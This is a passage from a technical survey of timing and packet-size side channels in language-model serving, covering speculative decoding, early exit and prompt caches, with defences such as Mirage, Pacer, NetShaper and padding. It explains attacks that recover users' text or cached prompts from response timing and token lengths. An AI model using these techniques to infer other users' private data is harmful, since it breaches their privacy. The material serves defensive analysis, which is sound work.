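| 10, 20, 30 and 40 ms | 20 ms | 1.85 bits | 70% |

The third column gives the entropy of the release time, which equals the mutual information here because the same input always takes the same exit. With four release times, padding removes only the small variations within each exit, and the observer still sees which exit the network used. With one release time, the leak is zero, but the user waits as long as if the network had no early exits.

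Each of the two-time schedules can leak at most 1 bit, but they differ a great deal. Releasing at 10 and 40 ms is slower than releasing at 20 and 40 ms and gives the sensitive inputs no protection. The first exit is the only one that is more common among the other inputs than among the sensitive ones, so the observer's best guess depends only on whether the network used that exit, which the 10 and 40 ms schedule reveals. A provider should therefore choose the release times by measuring how the sensitive inputs behave, not just by counting the release times.

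*Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* studies attackers who infer the exit from the response time to help determine whether a particular example was in a network's training data. The attack in *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) targets the input itself, and the attacker compares a response time with the distribution recorded for each exit. The experiments include a network running inside an enclave, a region of memory that the hardware encrypts, but encryption does not change how long the computation takes.

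*Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* (2022) considers delaying every answer to the time of the last exit, which completely hides which exit was used but gives up the speed gained by exiting early. It then proposes TimeGuard, which keeps more of that speed by instead adding a random delay drawn from the positive half of a normal distribution.

In the four-exit example, a spread of 10 ms adds 8 ms on average, so the mean wait is 28 ms. But 68% of the answers from the first exit arrive between 10 and 20 ms, before any other exit can produce an answer. An observer who repeats a first-exit query five times sees at least one answer in that window 99.7% of the time. The two-time schedule with releases at 20 and 40 ms is faster, and repeating a query against it reveals nothing new.

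A language model that picks an exit for every token leaks far more because the timing differences add up. If its tokens had the exit times in the example, a token would take 24 ms on average in sensitive text and 16 ms in other text. Over 300 tokens, the totals would be about 7.2 and 4.8 seconds, with chance variation of less than 0.2 seconds, so the total time would distinguish the two kinds of text almost perfectly. To be safe for every 300-token text, the release time would have to be 12 seconds, which is how long the full network takes.

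### Response time reveals length even without speculation

That calculation assumes a fixed number of tokens, but real replies vary in length. A model without any adaptive technique still needs one run per token, so its response time reveals the length of the reply. *Time Will Tell* found correlations between token count and generation time of 0.987 to 1.000 for four open models on local hardware, but only 0.370 for GPT-4o, which was reached over the internet.

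The main attack identifies the target language of a translation when the response arrives in one piece. The attacker knows the sizes of the encrypted input and output and the response time. Dividing the output size by the time gives a measure of bytes per token, which differs between languages because a model's vocabulary covers some languages better than others. The ratio of output size to input size is a second clue.

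The attacker used response times to identify the correct language out of ten with 83.2% accuracy after 50 translations by the same user on Tower, a translation model based on Llama 2. Accuracy was 82.5% with exact token counts, so response times reveal practically everything that the counts do. With the exact token count of a single translation, accuracy was 48%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Padding response time alone would not stop this attack, because the attacker was still right in about 70% of cases using only the ratio of output size to input size. The provider has to pad both response time and output size to their largest expected values. *Time Will Tell* estimates that this would increase Tower's latency by 93% and its data by 67%. Most of the added latency is due to Korean, which needs about twice as many tokens as the other languages. The two other translation models have vocabularies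 that are more even across languages, and padding would increase their latency by only about 13% but their data by 108%.

The second attack works on classifiers that explain their decisions, because explanations for one class tend to be longer than those for the other. When the example explanations in the prompt exaggerated this difference, the attacker correctly inferred GPT-4o's decision from the response time in 74.7% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the model for a 60-word explanation adds much less overhead than padding, but it is an unreliable defence. When the attacker had exact token counts, it lowered the attacker's success on GPT-4o from 88.2% to 61.9% but left it at about 80% on Gemma 2 9B.

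*Time Will Tell* lists speculative decoding among the possible reasons for GPT-4o's weak correlation. Because speculative decoding obscures a reply's length, a provider that switched it off would stop timing from revealing difficulty but make length easier to infer. Releasing all replies at a single target time hides both, provided that each is finished by then.

### How Mirage delays a stream

A fixed release time is too short when the server is busy and needlessly long when it is idle. *Mirage*, an add-on for the serving program SGLang, is the fullest recent prototype that varies the release time. It protects the shared prompt cache rather than speculation. In the attack it defends against, an attacker guesses how another tenant's prompt continues and sends each guess as a request. If the first token comes back quickly, that text was already in the cache. Without a defence, one such attack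 recovered 92.4% of the hidden tokens it targeted on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

For a protected request, the defence works as follows:

1. The server uses the cache as usual and generates the reply at full speed.
2. The gateway, the program that passes tokens on to the customer, calculates a target for the first token. The target lies at or above the 97th percentile of recent first-token times for uncached prompts.
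3. If the first token is ready earlier, the gateway holds it until the target. If it is ready later, the gateway sends it at once.
4. The gateway delays every later token by the same amount as the first.

The last step prevents a burst. Suppose a cached prompt yields its first token after 150 ms and another every 40 ms, and the target is 417 ms. If the gateway held only the first token, six more would be ready by 417 ms, and the customer would receive seven at once, then one every 40 ms. An uncached prompt produces no burst, so the burst would reveal the cache hit that the delay was meant to hide. If the gateway instead delays every token by 267 ms, they leave at 417, 457 and 497 ms and so on.

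The target follows the load because the gateway keeps re-estimating how long uncached prompts take. It fits a straight line to recent measurements, with a fixed overhead a and a time b per prompt token, and sets the target for a prompt of L tokens to

1.2 × (a + bL + R) + a random 0 to 10 ms,

where R is the 97th percentile of the recent deviations from the line. With the invented values a = 40 ms, b = 0.25 ms, L = 1,000 and R = 55 ms, the target is 414 to 424 ms. If a busier server doubles a, b and R, the fixed part of the target doubles too. An attacker who floods the server with requests only raises the target.

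Because a high-percentile target adds a lot of delay, *Mirage* also tested targets that add less. Drawing each target at random from the whole distribution of uncached times reduced the average delay from 35 to 10 ms, but a classifier could then partly tell cached from uncached prompts. Drawing only from the slowest 30% hid the difference in some runs but not in others. The gateway has too few recent measurements to reproduce the slow end of the distribution accurately, which it doesn't need to do when the target exceeds nearly all of them.

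### What the delay costs

The table gives the median time to the first token of a sensitive request on Llama 3 8B.

| Defence | Ordinary first request | During an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 149 ms | 151 ms |
| Delay only under suspicion | 150 ms | 418 ms |
| Delay every sensitive request | 417 ms | 416 ms |

Protection thus makes the first token take almost three times as long. Most users avoid this delay because the gateway slows replies only when someone seems to be probing. An attacker has to try many different continuations of the same text, which ordinary users rarely do. The gateway keeps a score for each sensitive text, which rises by 1 with every new continuation and decays by 0.5% a second. It delays replies while the score is above 1.

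Under that rule, a second new question about the same text triggers the delay even an hour later, because the first question's contribution to the score shrinks but never reaches zero. A threshold of 1.5, which the design also permits, would let a second question through without delay after 138 seconds. When all users shared one score in a stress test, the gateway delayed 93% of legitimate requests, which took 87 ms instead of 25 ms. With a separate score for each user, it delayed none, though this was tested only in simulation.

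The delay takes no time on the graphics processor, so it hardly affects goodput, the rate of successfully completed requests. In a test on Llama 3 8B in which the gateway delayed 5% of the traffic, goodput was indistinguishable from an undefended server's. The usual alternative is to give each tenant a separate cache, which forces the server to process shared text again for every tenant. The server with separate caches reached its limit at about 14 requests a second. At a load of 24 requests a second, the server with delays completed about 1.6 times as many requests as the one with separate caches.

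The difference is larger when 64 tenants share one sensitive text and the server is near capacity. At 16 requests a second, the first token took 542 ms without a defence, 611 ms with the delays and 1,858 ms with separate caches. At half that load, it took about 90 ms in all three cases.

### The bound and the estimate of 0.06 bits

In tests, the defence reduced one attack's recovery rate for hidden tokens from 92.4% to 0.2%, and another's from 59.4% to 0.4%. A third attack sends many guesses at once and relies on the order in which the replies return. The gateway stopped it by releasing those replies in random order.

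*Mirage* also bounds what a better attacker could learn. Let δ be the total variation distance between the distributions of first-token times for cached and uncached prompts after the delay. One probe leaks at most δ bits about whether the text was in the cache, because each time can be treated as coming from a distribution shared by both kinds of prompt with probability 1 − δ, and otherwise from one that reveals which kind it was. This assumes that the gaps between later tokens add no information once the observer knows the first-token time.

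The distance has an upper limit of its own:

δ ≤ (1 − 0.97) + estimation error + share of cached prompts that miss the target.

The 3% are uncached prompts whose responses take longer than the target time, which seldom happens with cached prompts. The other two terms depend on the server, so they must be measured before the limit can be calculated.

The paper estimates δ at about 0.06, or 0.06 bits per probe, and concludes that an attacker needs around 17 probes for each bit. The estimate comes from a classifier given 20 first-token times for each prompt, which reached an AUC of 0.53 (2 × 0.53 − 1 = 0.06). AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen cached prompt higher than a randomly chosen uncached one, so 0.5 is chance.

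*Mirage* applies that formula to the AUC, although it defines the estimate through balanced accuracy, the average of the classifier's success rates on cached and uncached prompts. If the classifier ranks prompts as well as possible, this does not underestimate the distance, because an AUC of 0.53 then corresponds to a distance between 0.03 and 0.06. If the ranking is poor, the estimate can be far too low. For example, if half of the cached prompts scored below every uncached one and half above, the AUC would be 0.5 even though the two groups did not overlap.

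The sample is also too small to distinguish 0.06 from zero. The test used 200 pairs of prompts, and the paper treats an AUC below 0.5 as equally far above 0.5, so random guessing would score about 0.52 on average.

More importantly, a classifier limits δ only from below, while the bound on the leak needs a value that δ does not exceed. A balanced accuracy of 53% proves a leak of only 0.003 bits. Other tests in the same paper did find more:

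| Model | What the classifier used | AUC | Same conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | First-token times, 20 repeats | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | First-token times | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek 14B | First-token times | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek 14B | Gaps between tokens | 0.63 | 0.26 |

The estimate of 0.06 bits per probe comes from the smallest model, on which the undefended attack recovered only 6.2% of the hidden tokens. At 0.26 bits per probe, an attacker might need 4 probes for each bit, instead of 17 at 0.06.

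The argument is also weak on repeated probes. The paper gives a bound of 1 − (1 − δ)^R for R repeats of a probe and calls it negligible, but if δ were 0.06 for a single probe, the bound would reach 0.71 after 20 repeats. The classifier already used 20 repeats, so the leak from a single probe is probably smaller than 0.06, but the calculation of 17 probes per bit assumes that 0.06 is the leak from one probe.

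On Llama 3 8B, a classifier that used only the gaps between tokens had an AUC of 0.90 without the defence and 0.53 with it. Delaying a whole stream by one amount leaves every gap unchanged, so the delay cannot have caused this drop. *Mirage* attributes the drop to targets that follow the current load, but the target affects only when the stream starts. Some other difference between the two test conditions may be responsible. The attack tests are better evidence for the defence than the estimate in bits.

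### From cached prompts to speculation

Much of the design would work for speculative decoding. The server could still draft and check at full speed while a gateway delayed the output and adjusted its target time to the load in the same way. The target would have to cover the text that is slowest to generate, instead of the slowest uncached prompt.

A single offset would not be enough to hide speculation, however. Suppose the gateway delays the easy 300-token reply by 4 seconds so that it and the hard reply both end at 8 seconds. The easy reply's tokens still arrive at 75 a second and the hard reply's at 37.5, and an observer can see the difference within a second. Preserving the gaps between tokens is reasonable for the cache, which mainly affects when a reply starts, but with speculation those gaps reveal the acceptance pattern. The gateway would have to hold the whole reply until the target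 time or send it at a fixed rate.

Delaying only suspicious requests would also fail against someone who records a victim's packets on the network, because that person sends no probes for the provider to detect. The provider would have to delay every sensitive reply, as in the last row of the table of first-token times. *Mirage* excludes token counts and the analysis of encrypted traffic from what it protects against.

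Another tenant may not need to probe the protected text. The gateway does not delay requests about harmless text, so the tenant can still use the queueing effect that Sun and Xiao measured, in which requests queued behind a cached prompt finish earlier. Sun and Xiao also examined defences that delay every response.

One such defence adds random noise with a standard deviation of 20 ms. In one analysis, an attacker who sends two well-timed requests can still distinguish a cached from an uncached prompt with an advantage of 0.994, where 1 means certainty.

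Latency buckets fail for a different reason. An attacker who can choose when to send requests can use the buckets to make a tiny timing difference easier to measure. Suppose the server releases first tokens only at multiples of 100 ms, and a cached prompt makes the attacker's request finish 5 ms earlier. Both finishing times usually fall into the same bucket. But Sun and Xiao point out that an attacker who knows when the server releases tokens can send a request that would finish just after a bucket boundary without the cached prompt. Finishing 5 ms earlier then moves the request into the previous bucket, so its response arrives 100 ms earlier.

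### Pacer: schedules that do not depend on the secret

*Mirage* leaks when a reply misses its target, because the gateway has nothing to send in its place. A system that can send filler avoids this. In *Pacer*, Mehta, Alzayat and colleagues built such a system for cloud servers shared by several customers. It protects against someone watching the network and against another customer on the same machine who infers the traffic from delays on the shared network connection.

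When a request arrives, Pacer picks a transmission schedule that sets when each packet of the response will leave. The choice may depend only on public information, such as the resolution of a video. At each scheduled time, Pacer sends a full-sized encrypted packet containing real data if any is ready and filler if not. A badly chosen schedule wastes time or bandwidth, but it doesn't reveal the content.

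Sending a packet at an exact moment is hard because other work on the machine can delay the sending program, usually by tens of nanoseconds but occasionally by tens of microseconds. Pacer therefore starts preparing each batch of packets 35 microseconds early, slightly more than the longest delay its developers observed, and then waits in a tight loop until the scheduled moment. This deals with the imprecise release times that Dantas and colleagues encountered in their bucketing experiments. Pacer's method uses two processor cores and limits a 10 gigabit-per-second connection to about 7.7 gigabits per second.

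Mehta and colleagues proved *noninterference*, meaning that the traffic reveals nothing about the secret, for a mathematical model of the system. In the real system, this guarantee also depends on no delay exceeding the allowance. In their test, a classifier identified four videos with over 99% confidence without the defence, but did no better than guessing when the defence was on.

On a website of medical pages, the schedule held the first packet until the 99th percentile of the server's normal response time. Pages took 10 to 18 times as long to arrive, and the server's peak throughput fell by 14.4%. With the 80th percentile, pages took only 3 to 5 times as long, but throughput fell by about 30% because requests that missed the schedule timed out. These multiples are larger than they would be for a language model, because the pages normally arrived within milliseconds. For streamed video,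 an initial delay of 30 to 400 ms per segment had no noticeable effect on playback.

Mehta and colleagues reduced the padding by sorting the 6,879 pages into three groups by size and padding each page to the largest in its group, which added 143% to the data on average. This scheme treats each page's group as public. In their test, 65%, 30% and 5% of requests went to the three groups, so an observer learned roughly 1.1 bits from each request.

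Rounding sizes up to multiples of 100, as Tamaraw does, added only 0.1% to the data, but it left 219 pages with a unique rounded size. Choosing the groups directly lets the provider set a minimum number of pages in each.

A language model provider cannot copy this step directly, because the length of a reply, unlike the size of a stored page, is not known until the model finishes. The provider would have to base the schedule on something public, such as a maximum length that the customer sets for all requests, and pad every reply to match. Pacer also assumes that each protected customer rents a whole processor. It hides contention on the network connection but not between requests that share a graphics processor.

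### NetShaper: noise with a privacy budget

Pacer fixes a schedule for each class of response. *NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the amount of traffic follow the load and adds enough noise to limit what an observer can learn from it. It runs on two gateways, for example one at a company and one at its service provider, connected by an encrypted tunnel.

At regular intervals, the sending gateway measures how many bytes are waiting, adds a random number drawn from a normal distribution, and sends that many bytes. If the total exceeds what is waiting, the gateway makes up the difference with dummy data. If the total is smaller, the remaining bytes wait for the next interval.

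The guarantee is *differential privacy*, which limits how much the probability of any observation can change when one stream of data replaces another. For two streams A and B and any set S of possible observations,

P(S | A) ≤ e^ε × P(S | B) + δ,

where ε is the privacy loss and δ is a small probability of failure (unrelated to the distance in *Mirage*), here one in a million. The promise covers pairs of streams that differ by no more than a chosen number of bytes within any time window of a chosen length. If ε is 1, an observer who considers A and B equally likely can become at most 73% sure of one of them, apart from the rare failures.

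The privacy loss grows with every interval. Sabzi and colleagues calculate that a setting with ε = 1 for each five-second window gives a total loss of 8.92 for a five-minute video and 38.8 for an hour. A loss of 8.92 could let an observer go from 50% to 99.99% certainty. It permits about 12.9 bits of min-entropy leakage, and identifying one of their 100 test videos takes only 6.6, so the setting guarantees almost no privacy for a whole video.

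Much less noise than the theory calls for stopped the classifiers that Sabzi and colleagues tried, a gap they acknowledge. Their best classifier recognised 40 videos with 99% accuracy on unprotected traffic but failed at values of ε up to about 1,000. Keeping ε at 1 over four intervals requires noise with a standard deviation of 18 megabytes, whereas an ε of 200 requires less than 0.3 megabytes. A provider that chooses the lower-noise setting relies on classifiers not improving.

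Most of the delay comes from the length of the interval. Small responses took 30 ms on average with 10 ms intervals, 51 ms with 50 ms intervals and 77 ms with 100 ms intervals. Shorter intervals require more measurements, which increases the privacy loss. The gateways could use about 88% of a 10 Gbit/s connection.

All users of a tunnel share the same noise, so the overhead per user falls as more people use it. NetShaper needed less extra data than Pacer once there were at least 11 simultaneous video streams or just over 40 web users. It needed about a thousandth as much as constant-rate sending, but Sabzi and colleagues had set that rate high enough for 1,000 simultaneous clients.

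Text is a much easier case than video because it involves so little data. The example server produces at most 125 tokens a second, or about 600 bytes excluding the wrappers around the tokens, so any two replies differ by at most that amount in one second. An 8-second reply takes 80 measurements at 100 ms intervals. If the video figures are scaled up, a total loss of 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of roughly 19 kilobytes per interval.

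The tunnel would then carry about 77 kilobytes of filler a second, shared by all its users. In about half the intervals the noise would be negative and the gateway would usually send nothing, so text would often arrive a few tenths of a second late. Because the filler continues after a reply ends, the guarantee would cover the reply's length as well as its difficulty. The guarantee would still weaken with each further reply, and it would hide nothing from a tenant who times the shared processor.

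## Performance measurements: switching the optimisation off for some tenants

A provider can turn off speculation for sensitive customers instead of hiding the timing differences it causes. The server then drafts no tokens for the large model to accept or reject, so there is no acceptance pattern to hide. On the example server, each 40 ms step produces exactly one token, and a 300-token reply takes 12 seconds whether the text is easy or hard to predict.

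Switching off early exit means running every layer for every token. As Gu and colleagues explain, adaptive models save money because they use less computation on average than at their maximum. A customer who opts out always uses the maximum.

How much switching the optimisation off slows inference depends on how much time the optimisation was saving. Published measurements of speculative decoding range from more than three times the speed of ordinary decoding to slower than ordinary decoding.

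### What the serving programs allow

A provider could disable speculation with a flag on each request, a setting for each customer, or a separate pool of servers. Only the separate pool clearly works with all three of the main serving programs.

In vLLM, the operator turns speculation on when the server starts. vLLM's general guide, *Speculative Decoding*, recommends it for low to medium loads. vLLM's per-request settings include one for skipping the cache of earlier prompts, but none for skipping speculation. An earlier version marked some requests as incompatible with speculation, including any that used a repetition penalty or asked for token probabilities. A customer could apparently have opted out by setting a penalty too small to affect the text.

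The newer controls respond to server load rather than to which customer sent a request. vLLM (2024) announced plans to adjust the number of drafted tokens automatically. The example in vLLM's *Dynamic Speculative Decoding* drafts three tokens per step for up to 64 simultaneous requests, one for 65 to 128, and none above that. SGLang's *Adaptive speculative decoding* describes a mode that chooses one draft length for the whole batch, the set of requests that the server processes together. The choice depends on how many drafted tokens the large model has recently accepted, averaged over the batch. By default, this mode stops drafting at 64 requests.

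TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving program, is the least flexible. According to NVIDIA's *Speculative Decoding*, it drafts tokens for every request, and there is "currently no way to dynamically disable speculation". A proposed change in NVIDIA's code repository would turn speculation off above a set number of simultaneous requests, but it would do so for all requests at once.

A per-request flag would probably not be hard to add. LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* (2026) describes a method that checks a different number of drafted tokens for each request in a batch. In vLLM's version (2026), the scheduler estimates each drafted token's chance of acceptance and checks only the most promising ones. The scheduler could check none for a protected request, although neither project proposes this use.

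A provider can already protect some customers by serving them from a separate pool with speculation off, but it cannot easily change that setting later. *Speculative decoding*, a guide from the cloud provider CoreWeave, describes speculation as a setting for a whole deployment. Adding it to an existing deployment restarts the servers, which then download the model again. A separate pool therefore suits a hospital that opts out permanently better than a user who wants protection for one conversation. A small pool may also run in smaller, less efficient batches.

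### The cost formula

Suppose speculation raises throughput by a factor S, and a share s of all tokens opts out. If a token takes one unit of computing time with speculation, it takes S units without. The average token then takes

(1 − s) + sS = 1 + s(S − 1).

If the optimisation is off for 5% of tokens and S is 2, computing time rises by a factor of 1.05. If it is off for 20% and S is 2.5, the factor is 1.3, so the provider needs 30% more servers or has to turn away 23% of the traffic.

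The share s is measured in tokens, so a few customers who generate long reports can matter more than many who ask short questions. The effect also depends on whose text loses the speed-up. On the example server, speculation makes easy text 3 times as fast and hard text 1.5 times as fast. If half of all tokens are easy, the overall speed-up S is 2. Opting out 5% of the tokens then increases computing time by 6.7% if they are all easy and 3.3% if they are all hard.

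Real customers can differ even more. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, tested a method that drafts by copying phrases from earlier in the conversation. When Llama 3 70B edited code, the average yield ranged from about 1 to 15 tokens per step, depending on the request. A software company whose requests resemble the 15-token ones would lose far more speed by opting out than a company whose text has little repetition.

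The formula also applies to early exit. In the earlier calculation, where 90% of tokens exit after a quarter of the layers, S is about 3.1, so a 20% opt-out increases computing time by 42%. However, such high exit rates greatly reduce quality, so the customers who opt out would also get better answers.

### How far the gain shrinks on busy servers

NVIDIA lists speed-ups of 3.0 to 3.6 times for Llama 3.1 405B, so a tenant that opts out could lose a lot of speed. Liu and colleagues point out, however, that earlier evaluations often used a batch size of one, meaning that the server had a single request to work on.

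When a server is handling few requests, memory is the bottleneck, and checking a few extra tokens adds almost no time. With many requests, computation becomes the bottleneck, and every drafted token takes processing time that another request could have used.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how large this effect could be. On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B checked three drafted tokens per step, so it computed probabilities at four positions and produced 2.25 tokens per step on average. That is 1.8 positions per output token, compared with one in ordinary decoding. If throughput depended only on the number of positions computed, speculation would cut it to 56% of its normal level. But with a single request, speculation raised throughput by a factor of 1.65.

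Drafting more tokens increases the speed-up under light load but reduces it under heavy load. With a branching draft of 21 tokens, each step yielded 2.92 tokens, and the speed-up for a single request rose to 1.85. By a batch size of 64, this wider draft was slower than no speculation in every test, while the three-token draft was still faster.

The table adds measurements from three other sources. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested a coding agent on vLLM, Red Hat (2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, and *Hardware-aware dynamic speculative decoding* (Cohere, 2026) tested Cohere's own model, Command A. All three drafted with EAGLE or its successor, EAGLE-3. The fourth column applies the cost formula to a 20% opt-out.

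| Model and task | Requests at once | S | Computing time, 20% opt out | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, coding agent | 1 | over 2.5 | over 1.30 | *AgentSpec* |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 1 | 1.73 | 1.15 | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 70B, chat | 32 | 1.72 | 1.14 | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 128 | 1.21 | 1.04 | Liu and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120B, code | 100 | 1.24 | 1.05 | Red Hat |
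| Command A, adaptive drafts | 128 | 1.08 | 1.02 | Cohere |
| Command A, adaptive drafts | 256 | 1.02 | 1.00 | Cohere |
| Command A, always three drafts | 256 | about 0.83 | 0.97 | Cohere |

In the last row, opting out saves computing time because speculation was slowing the server down. The 0.83 is calculated from two of Cohere's comparisons, in which adaptive drafting was about 23% faster than always drafting three tokens and 1.8% faster than not drafting.

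The load at which speculation stops speeding up inference varies widely. In *AgentSpec*, speculation was slower than ordinary decoding at batch sizes above 32. *JS²* (2026) found that on two older graphics processors, the RTX 4090 and the A100, even a single drafted token can slow a sufficiently busy server. Red Hat measured gains with up to 200 simultaneous requests, and the vLLM project measured gains with up to 256 when running DeepSeek-V4-Pro on eight recent processors.

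Part of the difference comes from the type of model. Command A is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Gpt-oss-120B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Cohere explains that at medium batch sizes the server has to load nearly all the experts anyway, so checking extra tokens adds little work. Long prompts also help speculation, because the server has to read the stored results for earlier tokens, so memory remains the bottleneck even in large batches. But no simple rule covers every case. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) reports that the gain grew with batch size on Llama 3.1 8B and shrank on the much larger Llama 4 Maverick.

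Kong, Shavit and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, offer a formula for the effect of load. They found that the time to complete a request on vLLM closely follows

L = C₁ / (1 − R × C₂),

where R is the number of requests per second, C₁ is the time a request takes on an idle server, and C₂ measures how much each request adds to the load. Speculation changes both constants. If it multiplies C₁ by a and C₂ by b, replies arrive faster by a factor of

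(1/a) × (1 + (1 − b) × r/(1 − r)),

where r is the load as a fraction of what the server could handle without speculation. For example, if a is 0.5 and b is 1.2, speculation makes replies twice as fast on an idle server and 1.6 times as fast at half load. At 71% load it makes no difference, and above that it slows replies down.

Kong and colleagues always measured a below 1, and usually measured b above 1 except when the large model accepted nearly all drafts. This agrees with the results for Command A but not with Red Hat's, where speculation raised the server's peak throughput, so a provider has to measure S on its own servers.

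The provider should measure the speedup, S, at the load where it would have to buy more hardware. At night, S might be 2.5, so a customer who opts out waits 2.5 times as long, but the extra computing time uses processors that would otherwise be idle. At peak hours, S is usually much closer to 1. In the table's tests with at least 100 simultaneous requests, a 20% opt-out adds at most 5% overhead.

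### When the drafts are rejected

S also depends on the text being processed. *Speedbumps* measures how much of the speed-up remains when someone adds 20 specially chosen tokens to a document so that the large model rejects more drafts. The experiments used Vicuna 13B, an older open model, and ran one request at a time.

The largest effect was on news summaries with EAGLE-3. The average yield fell from 5.68 tokens per step to 1.77, and the speed-up fell from 3.40 to 1.42. When the model chose words more randomly, the speed-up fell from 2.78 to 0.96, making speculation slower than ordinary decoding. For programming with EAGLE-3, the speed-up fell only from 3.60 to 3.46.

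If 10% of a server's tokens come from summaries attacked in this way, then at the first pair of speed-ups each of those tokens takes 3.40/1.42 = 2.4 times as long as planned, and total computing time rises by 14%. Disabling speculation for the same tokens would raise it by 24%. An attacker can add slightly more computing time than disabling would, but only by making the large model reject practically every drafted token, so that the drafting is wasted too. A provider with enough capacity to run without speculation is therefore nearly safe from such attacks as well.

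These attacks are hard to carry out against a closed model because the attacker needs a copy of the large model to find the right tokens. The added tokens also badly damaged the summaries, which makes the attack easier to notice. However, *Speedbumps* suggests that an attacker could use a visible acceptance pattern to tune the tokens against a live service. Disabling speculation would prevent this tuning.

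On a shared server, speculation provides less speed-up for an attack to remove, but the work wasted on rejected drafts could slow down other customers. *Speedbumps* raises this possibility but does not test it. If an attack makes speculation too slow, the provider may have to switch to ordinary decoding anyway.

### What disabling removes and what it leaves

Disabling the optimisation hides difficulty from the network observer, since both 300-token replies arrive over 300 equal steps. Unlike delaying the output, it should also hide difficulty from another tenant, because both replies occupy the processor for the same 12 seconds.

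The length of the reply remains visible, and is easier to infer because speculation no longer obscures it.

With speculation, a packet often contains several tokens, and its size reveals only their total length. Disabling speculation also puts just one token in each packet, so the packet's size reveals that token's length. The provider therefore still has to pad the packets, although each needs room for only one token instead of five. On the idealised server, the padded stream then looks exactly like constant-rate release with a 40 ms clock and leaks only the reply's length.

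On a real server, the gaps between tokens still vary with what the other customers are doing. All requests in a batch wait for the same step to finish, and a step takes longer when the server checks more drafted tokens. According to vLLM, this time rises in jumps because the server rounds batches up to certain sizes. A batch of 121 tokens, for example, takes about as long as one of 128.

This variation reveals little about the protected customer's text, but it could reveal something about neighbouring tenants' text. A tenant might opt out of speculation to learn about the others, because a stream that produces one token per step makes their drafts easier to time. Placing tenants who opt out in a separate pool avoids this, since no one in that pool uses drafts.

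Even with the optimisation off, the step time of a mixture-of-experts model may depend slightly on the text, because the server loads more parameters when the tokens in a batch need many different experts. None of the performance studies measured whether an observer could detect this variation.

### Disabling compared with delay

Delaying finished output takes the customer's time but almost no processor time, as *Mirage* found for cached prompts. Disabling takes both.

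Based on Red Hat's measurements on code, disabling speculation raises the estimated cost of a million output tokens from $3.56 to $4.41 at the load with the highest throughput. A provider could charge the extra 85 cents, or 24%, to the customers who ask for speculation to be disabled. In a test with long documents on one processor, speculation raised peak throughput by only 4%, so the surcharge would be much smaller.

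If the only concern is someone watching the network, a clock is a better choice than disabling speculation whenever speculation saves computing time. Disabling is worth the extra computing time if other tenants are a concern. It also avoids the safety margin that a clock needs. If steps average 40 ms but sometimes take 50 ms, a fully safe clock has to tick every 50 ms, and the 300-token reply takes 15 seconds. Without speculation or a clock, the same reply takes about 12 seconds, although the gaps between tokens reveal how busy the server is.

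### Does a steady stream mark a customer as sensitive?

If only a few customers opt out, a network observer can pick out their streams, because they carry one token per packet at a steady pace while other customers' tokens arrive in bursts. The observer can't tell how difficult the text is, but may conclude that these customers have something to hide.

Suppose 2% of customers are clinics. All of them opt out of the optimisation, and so do 3% of the other customers. An observer who sees a steady stream in a customer's traffic would raise the estimated chance that the customer is a clinic from 2% to about 40%.

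This matters less if the observer already knows who the customer is, for instance because the traffic comes from a hospital's own network. It matters more for individual users at home, and most of all if they can switch protection on for one conversation at a time, because doing so would show which conversations they consider private. A setting that covers all of a customer's traffic avoids this.

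More of the customers that aren't clinics could also opt out. If 20% of them did so in the example, the chance that a steady stream belongs to a clinic would fall from 40% to 9%. The share of tokens generated without speculation would rise from about 5% to 22%, assuming that all customers generate the same number of tokens. With Red Hat's S of 1.24, the extra computing time would rise from 1.2% to 5.2%.

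A provider can remove the mark completely by switching the optimisation off for a whole endpoint (the address through which customers reach a model), so that every stream from it is steady. Setting s to 1 in the computing-time formula gives a factor of S, so this would take 24% more computing time on Red Hat's server and about 2% more on Cohere's with 256 requests and adaptive drafts. The endpoint must also serve ordinary customers, because an address used only by clinics would identify them as clearly as a steady stream.

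Servers that stop drafting under heavy load provide the same cover without any extra measures, but only while they are busy. With SGLang's default adaptive settings, nobody gets drafted tokens when 64 or more requests run together, so a protected customer looks like everyone else. When traffic drops at night, drafting resumes for the others and the protected customer stands out again. To prevent this, the provider would have to keep drafting off for the whole endpoint at night too. The provider would lose little because it has spare processors then, but users would lose the most speed.

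## What commercial services do and still reveal

Since 2024, several providers have padded their encrypted streams to hide the length of each token. Researchers test these services by sending prompts as ordinary customers and recording the encrypted replies. This lets them measure what leaks under real load on a real network, but they cannot switch speculative decoding on and off or see why a packet left the server when it did.

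### Token lengths and the first padding

In early 2024, many chatbots sent each token in its own message without padding, so packet sizes revealed how many characters each token had. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained a language model to turn these sequences of lengths back into text. Their attack, which did not depend on speculative decoding, led to the first padding.

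A huge number of sentences can share the same token lengths, but chatbots reuse stock phrases, especially at the start of an answer. The attackers trained their model on sample answers from the same chatbot and gave it each recovered sentence as context for the next. The model accurately reconstructed 27% of the responses and inferred the topic of 53%.

Weiss and colleagues suggested three remedies: adding random padding to each message, sending tokens in larger groups, and sending the whole response at once. They had contacted the affected companies in February 2024, and most fixed their systems within a month. Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic had not replied after six weeks.

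The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare chose random padding. Its *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes a new field, "p", that the server adds to every message and fills with a random number of characters. In the example, the padding is 2 to 37 characters long and the tokens are 2 to 9 characters long. Customers did not have to change their software, because it ignores the new field.

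Cloudflare also pads replies from other companies' models when customers route them through its gateway. This protects the connection between the gateway and the customer, but not the one between the model's provider and the gateway.

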